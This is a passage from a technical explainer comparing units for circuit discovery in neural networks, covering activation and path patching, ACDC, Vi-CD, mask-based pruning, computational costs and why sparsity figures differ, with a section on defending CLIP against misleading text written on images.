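A researcher can avoid much of this trade-off by tracing each image separately and counting how often each connection appears. If the snout connection appears in 50 of 100 dog photographs, the researcher can check whether those 50 are the portraits. This takes more computation than tracing one circuit for the whole class, but it distinguishes a connection that is weak in every image from one that is strong in only half of them.

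## Neurons or larger components as the parts of a circuit

Most of the circuits discussed so far consist of neurons, but researchers also build circuits from learned features, attention heads and whole blocks. The choice of unit determines how many parts there are to search and what a connection between two parts means. GPT-2 small, for example, has 12 layers, each with an attention block of 12 heads and a feed-forward block of 3,072 hidden neurons:

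| Unit | What it does | Number in GPT-2 small |
|---|---|---|
| Block | Carries out a whole attention or feed-forward step | 24 |
| Attention head | Copies information between words or patches | 144 |
| Feed-forward neuron | Computes one entry of a hidden list | 36,864 |
| Learned feature | Responds to a pattern in a layer's activations | Chosen before training |

Each head and block adds its output to the residual stream, a running sum that later components take as input. A head in layer 2 can therefore directly affect a block in layer 9. In a circuit made of heads and blocks, a connection is one component's contribution to another's input.

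### Activation patching and ACDC

Activation patching compares a clean input, which elicits the behaviour of interest, with a corrupted input, which lacks the evidence for it. Researchers run the network on both, then run it on the clean input again with one component's activation replaced by its value from the corrupted run. This ablates the component with a counterfactual value. If the clean input is a dog on a lawn and the corrupted one is the same lawn without the dog, patching a component that only processes grass changes almost nothing.

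Path patching replaces the signal along a single connection. Suppose a feed-forward block receives 3 from one head, 2 from another and 1 from the image itself, for a total of 6. (The real contributions are long lists of numbers.) If the first head would send only 0.5 on the corrupted image, patching its connection to this block lowers the total to 3.5, while every other component still receives 3 from that head. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) defines the effect of the connection from component $i$ to component $j$ as

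$$s_{ij}(x) = M(f(x)) - M(f(x_{[e_{ij} \leftarrow \tilde{h}]}))$$

where $f$ is the network, $M$ a measure of its output, and $\tilde{h}$ the value that replaces the signal on connection $e_{ij}$.

ACDC, by Conmy and colleagues, uses path patching to search for a circuit:

1. Start at the output, with every connection in the network intact.

2. Patch one incoming connection. If the output changes by less than a threshold $\tau$, leave the connection patched, which removes it from the circuit. Otherwise, restore it.

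3. Repeat this for the other incoming connections, then move back to the next component that still has a connection to the circuit.

4. Stop at the input. The connections that remain are the circuit.

With $\tau = 0.5$, ACDC would remove a connection that lowers the "dog" logit by 0.3 and keep one that lowers it by 2. Ten removals that each lower the logit by 0.3 could still lower it by 3 in total, so $\tau$ doesn't limit the total drop.

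*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy et al., 2023) tests ACDC on GPT-2 small's ability to complete phrases like "from the year 1743 to the year 17" with a later year. ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 connections, and researchers had already found all 68 by hand. These connections covered all five types of component in the known circuit.

*Sheaf Discovery with Joint Computation Graph Pruning and Flexible Granularity* (2024) objects that ACDC's circuits don't work like the original model when isolated. During the search, removed connections still carry activations from the corrupted input, which can include information the circuit needs. For example, a corrupted sentence about a war still indicates that a year comes next.

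ACDC is also slow because it has to run the network for every connection it tests. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) instead uses a method called EAP, which estimates the effects of all connections at once from gradients. A later version, EAP-IG, uses integrated gradients.

### Vi-CD

In *Seeing Through Circuits*, Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues adapt ACDC to vision transformers. Their method, Vi-CD, finds a circuit for a class in a graph of attention heads and feed-forward blocks. To shorten the search, Vi-CD gives all heads in a layer one shared input node, but each head keeps its own outgoing connections. For ViT-B, which has 12 layers of 12 heads, this reduces the number of possible connections from 11,611 to 2,041.

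Researchers can corrupt a sentence by changing a word, but removing an object from a photograph means changing many patches. Żukowska and colleagues therefore use a dataset in which software has replaced the object with plausible background, a process called inpainting. For each class, they take 128 photographs that the network classifies correctly, together with their inpainted copies.

Vi-CD then prunes connections as ACDC does, using the change in the target class's logit. ACDC more often uses KL divergence, according to *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026). KL divergence measures the shift in the output probabilities as a whole, whereas the logit measures only support for the target class. The researchers chose a threshold for each class so that the circuit kept more than 80 percent of the network's performance.

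On ViT-B, Vi-CD's circuits reached near-perfect accuracy with fewer than 10 percent of the connections, or about 200. They were roughly ten times sparser than equally accurate circuits from EAP-IG, and EAP did little better than removing connections at random. All the methods searched the same graph, so these results are evidence for testing connections one by one instead of estimating their effects. The comparison did not test whether heads and blocks are better units than neurons.

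The accuracy figure covers only images of the circuit's own class, as in other studies of class circuits. The removed connections also still carry information about the background. This information alone can't explain the result, because random circuits had it too and did far worse, but the circuit still had help from the rest of the network in recognising the object.

Inpainting also determines what Vi-CD can find. The background is the same in both images, so patching connections that carry only background information has almost no effect. The researchers present this as an advantage because it directs the search towards the object, but the circuit for "bee" would omit a green background even if the network relied on it. To find such a shortcut, a researcher would keep the object and replace the background.

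### Defending CLIP against misleading text

Żukowska and colleagues also used Vi-CD to study attacks in which a word written on an image misleads CLIP. They chose 13 words that worked well as attacks, such as "orange" and "espresso". The image with the word was the clean input and the image without it was the corrupted input, so the circuit carried the effect of the text.

For each component in the circuit, they averaged the difference between its outputs with and without the text. This gives a direction $v$ that represents the text. They then subtracted part of that direction from the component's output $h$:

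$$h_{\text{steered}} = h - \alpha \max(0, c)\, v, \qquad c \approx \frac{h \cdot v}{\lVert v \rVert^2}$$

If $h$ is (3, 1) and $v$ is (1, 0), then $c$ is 3. A strength of $\alpha = 1$ gives (0, 1), which removes the text component entirely, and $\alpha = 0.5$ gives (1.5, 1). The results, in percent, were:

| Text on the image | Attack success | Accuracy on attacked images | Accuracy on normal images |
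|---|---|---|---|
| One large word | 39.1 → 2.8 | 34.7 → 50.0 | 57.0 → 55.8 |
| Many small words | 39.4 → 1.6 | 34.7 → 49.1 | 57.1 → 55.7 |
| Words along the border | 39.5 → 3.1 | 34.4 → 45.0 | 57.1 → 49.9 |

Attack success is the share of images for which CLIP's top answer was the written word. The researchers chose the steering strength that cut attack success by about 90 percent, so the size of the fall was largely set in advance. The model lost little accuracy on normal images, except with text along the border, and this result is more informative than the fall in attack success. When the researchers steered the same number of connections outside the circuit, attack success didn't fall until the model's general performance had become much worse. This is good evidence that the circuit contains components that carry information about the text.

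The circuits were less specific in a second experiment, which added words for weapons to image captions. CLIP matched harmless images to these captions 11.7 percent of the time. Steering along weapon circuits reduced this to about 5 percent, but steering along random connections also reduced it, to about 9 percent.

### What is encoded and how it is routed

Żukowska and colleagues argue that neuron circuits show which information a network encodes but not how the network routes it. They add that a neuron with several meanings may belong to several circuits, and that a method based on connections can remove the neuron's role in one circuit while preserving its role in another.

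The first claim is too broad because some methods also score the connections between neurons. Granular Concept Circuits and NeurFlow both do this, and Rajaram and colleagues blocked such connections to make CLIP ignore misleading text. Arora and colleagues go further and separate a neuron's direct effect on another neuron from its effect through other feed-forward neurons.

The argument is stronger for tests of these circuits, because most of the ablations remove whole neurons instead of edges. It also applies to attention, since an edge in Granular Concept Circuits doesn't identify the head that carried a signal from one patch to another.

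Vi-CD has similar limits. Because all heads in a layer share an input, a connection doesn't show which of the 12 heads uses the signal. A connection also doesn't show what information it carries. The defence against misleading text changed each component's whole output, which affected every connection leaving it, so it supports the choice of components more than the choice of connections. Żukowska and colleagues suggest combining the two levels by finding which neurons carry the most interpretable information along a connection.

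### The case for neurons in language models

Arora and colleagues compared hidden neurons in Llama 3.1 8B with features from sparse autoencoders on subject–verb agreement. When they ranked both by integrated gradients, the neuron circuits had to be only somewhat larger to perform equally well. Researchers had turned to learned features because they expected neuron circuits to be too large and too hard to interpret, and this result challenges the first expectation.

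Most of the remaining gap came from the ranking method. The researchers switched to RelP, which computes gradients as if each nonlinear operation were linear near the current input. For example, when an operation multiplies $x$ by a factor that depends on $x$, RelP treats the factor as a constant. RelP needs one backward pass, while their version of integrated gradients needs ten. With RelP, neurons formed circuits about as small as those made of learned features.

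They also scored connections among the 1,000 highest-ranked neurons. Circuits with about 100,000 connections preserved more than 80 percent of the model's preference for the correct verb. Although these circuits have few neurons, they have far too many connections for a person to read.

In a second experiment, the researchers asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The method found 257 neurons, from which they picked 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capitals of other states. However, changing the "state" group had no effect on the top answer, and the 23 neurons leave most of the circuit unexplained.

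Agreement and state capitals may also be unusually favourable cases. Shilov and colleagues studied groups of neurons more broadly in the same family of models. They found that the six neurons that promote vowels after "an" were nearly sufficient in their layers. Keeping only those six, plus four neurons that matter for many prompts, out of 86,016 changed the output by a median KL divergence of 0.053, compared with 4.99 when the researchers removed the six. But across millions of new prompts, groups of up to 128 neurons explained the contribution of at least one layer in only 10.3 percent of cases, and of at least twelve layers in 3.3 percent. The remaining prompts may involve computation spread over many neurons, or groups that the search missed.

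Learned features also have drawbacks that neurons avoid, because they require training and don't fully reproduce the model's computation. In *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models*, Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) trained a replacement for every feed-forward block in Gemma-3-4B, using 360,000 examples of text and images. Each replacement has 163,840 features, 16 times the number of hidden neurons in the block, but only 48 are active at a time. The graph needs extra "error" nodes for what the replacements fail to reproduce. The researchers also ran their interventions on the modified model, so the results are less direct evidence about the original.

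### Unneeded neurons inside useful blocks

A circuit of whole blocks treats every neuron in a selected block as part of the circuit. Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery*, tested whether all those neurons are needed. Their method gives every block, head and neuron a mask $m$ between 0 and 1, which mixes its activations on the clean and corrupted inputs:

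$$h = m\, h_{\text{clean}} + (1 - m)\, h_{\text{corrupted}}$$

If a neuron's activation is 4 on the clean input and 1 on the corrupted one, a mask of 0.5 sets it to 2.5. Training adjusts all the masks together, rewarding correct answers and similarity to the full model and penalising every unit that stays on. At the end, each mask becomes 0 or 1. Removing a block also removes everything inside it.

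On a task in which GPT-2 small must identify who receives an object, the method removed 73.6 percent of the hidden neurons. It dropped six of the 12 feed-forward blocks entirely and removed 47 percent of the neurons in the other six. Accuracy was 95.8 percent, compared with 95.2 percent for Edge Pruning, which learns masks for connections and kept every feed-forward block.

Haider and colleagues conclude that many neurons in coarser circuits are unnecessary. They are unnecessary for accuracy, but the KL divergence from the full model was 0.47, compared with 0.17 for Edge Pruning. Some of the removed neurons therefore affected the output without changing which name ranked higher. Because training also rewards correct answers, the masks may select a subnetwork that solves the task somewhat differently from the full model.

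Training masks may matter as much as the choice of unit. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) uses single neurons and other individual channels throughout, and reports that learned masks found much smaller circuits than ranking by attribution did at every performance level tested.

### What each level costs

Gradient-based methods take little extra time to score smaller units, because one backward pass scores thousands of units as easily as a few. Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* using CircuitKIT, a software library that runs 13 discovery methods. On Llama-3.2-1B, EAP-IG took 140 seconds to score 528 heads and feed-forward blocks, and 147 seconds to score 1,179,648 "neurons".

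Nearly nine-tenths of those "neurons" appear to be entries in the outputs of attention heads, since the total matches 131,072 hidden feed-forward neurons plus 2,048 output entries for each of the model's 512 heads. By default, CircuitKIT also counts entries in the feed-forward output as neurons. A researcher has to select the hidden neurons instead, and using those gave Arora and colleagues much smaller circuits.

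The neuron-level circuit performed no better than the circuit of heads and blocks. Each kept 70 percent of its units and fully recovered the behaviour when the other units took their corrupted values. When Seth and colleagues set the other units to zero instead, the circuit of heads and blocks recovered 35 percent of the behaviour and the neuron-level circuit recovered 24 percent.

The running time of searches that test connections one at a time depends much more on the size of the unit. In GPT-2 small, ACDC took 3,322 seconds, including evaluation, and EAP-IG took 87 seconds. The network has about 623 million pairs of hidden neurons in different layers, so testing every pair at a tenth of a second each would take about two years. CircuitKIT therefore runs ACDC only on heads and blocks.

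Learned masks avoid this problem if they apply to units instead of connections. Haider and colleagues report the following for GPT-2 small:

| Method | What it removes | Time (seconds) | Memory (gigabytes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | Connections | 21 | 72.8 |
| Edge Pruning | Connections | 2,756 | 33.4 |
| DiscoGP, from *Sheaf Discovery* | Connections and single weights | 2,926 | 17.6 |
| Haider and colleagues | Blocks, heads and neurons | 350 | 6.3 |

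EAP's memory use is high partly because the researchers loaded the whole dataset at once. Their method needs fewer computational resources than the other two methods that learn masks, but it doesn't identify which of the remaining units exchange information.

### Why sparsity figures don't compare

The same circuit can look very sparse or not sparse at all, depending on whether one counts neurons or larger components. For example, a circuit of 200 neurons spread over all 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B leaves out more than 99.9 percent of the hidden neurons but none of the feed-forward blocks.

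Haider and colleagues' results for the name task illustrate the problem:

| Method | Connections removed | Hidden neurons removed | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 96.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Edge Pruning | 94.8% | 0% | 95.2% |
| Haider and colleagues | 93.7% | 73.6% | 95.8% |

Haider and colleagues' circuit is the least sparse of the three when measured by connections but by far the sparsest when measured by neurons. Both comparisons depend on how the researchers converted between connections and neurons. For the other methods, they counted a neuron as removed only if it had lost all its connections, which can't happen while its block stays in the circuit. For their own method, they assumed that all remaining heads and blocks were connected, which probably overstates the number of connections. Sparsity also means little if a circuit performs badly, and EAP's circuit never gave the right answer.

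Even when two percentages both refer to connections between heads and blocks, they may not be comparable. ViT-B and GPT-2 small both have 12 layers of 12 heads, but Vi-CD's graph of ViT-B has 2,041 connections and the graph of GPT-2 small has about 32,000. Vi-CD's count is smaller because the heads in a layer share an input. The GPT-2 small figure matches a count in which every head has three separate inputs, which gives 32,491. Ten percent of the connections is about 200 in the first graph and 3,200 in the second.

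A fair comparison between a circuit of neurons and a circuit of larger components would use the same model, behaviour, replacement values and level of performance. It would report both the number and the percentage of units in each circuit, and would convert both circuits to the smaller unit. One feed-forward block in GPT-2 small would then count as 3,072 neurons, unless the researcher shows that some of them are unnecessary.

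### Choosing a unit

Heads and blocks suit questions about how information moves, such as how a word written on one part of an image affects the model's answer for the whole image. They also suit a first survey of a large model, because there are few enough of them to test by patching.

Neurons suit questions about content, such as whether a network uses fur to recognise dogs, because researchers can look at the inputs that activate them most. They are also the natural choice for editing a model, since an edit can target one neuron without affecting the rest of its block. But a circuit that scores well under patching doesn't necessarily show which parts can be removed. In one experiment, Seth and colleagues ranked the parts of a language model in ten ways and removed the lowest-ranked 30 percent under each ranking. Rankings with better patching scores tended to preserve less accuracy (a correlation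 of −0.78).

Learned features are worth training when the neurons that matter are polysemantic and splitting them by their inputs doesn't help. The researcher should then check how much of the output passes through the error nodes, because the circuit doesn't explain that part.

A researcher can also combine levels by first finding the important blocks and then searching for neurons inside them. This saves work but can miss neurons with opposite effects. If one neuron in a block raises the "dog" logit by 3 and another lowers it by 3, patching the whole block leaves the logit unchanged, so the researcher discards the block and both neurons with it. Scoring all neurons with gradients before discarding any blocks would reveal many such pairs with little extra computation.
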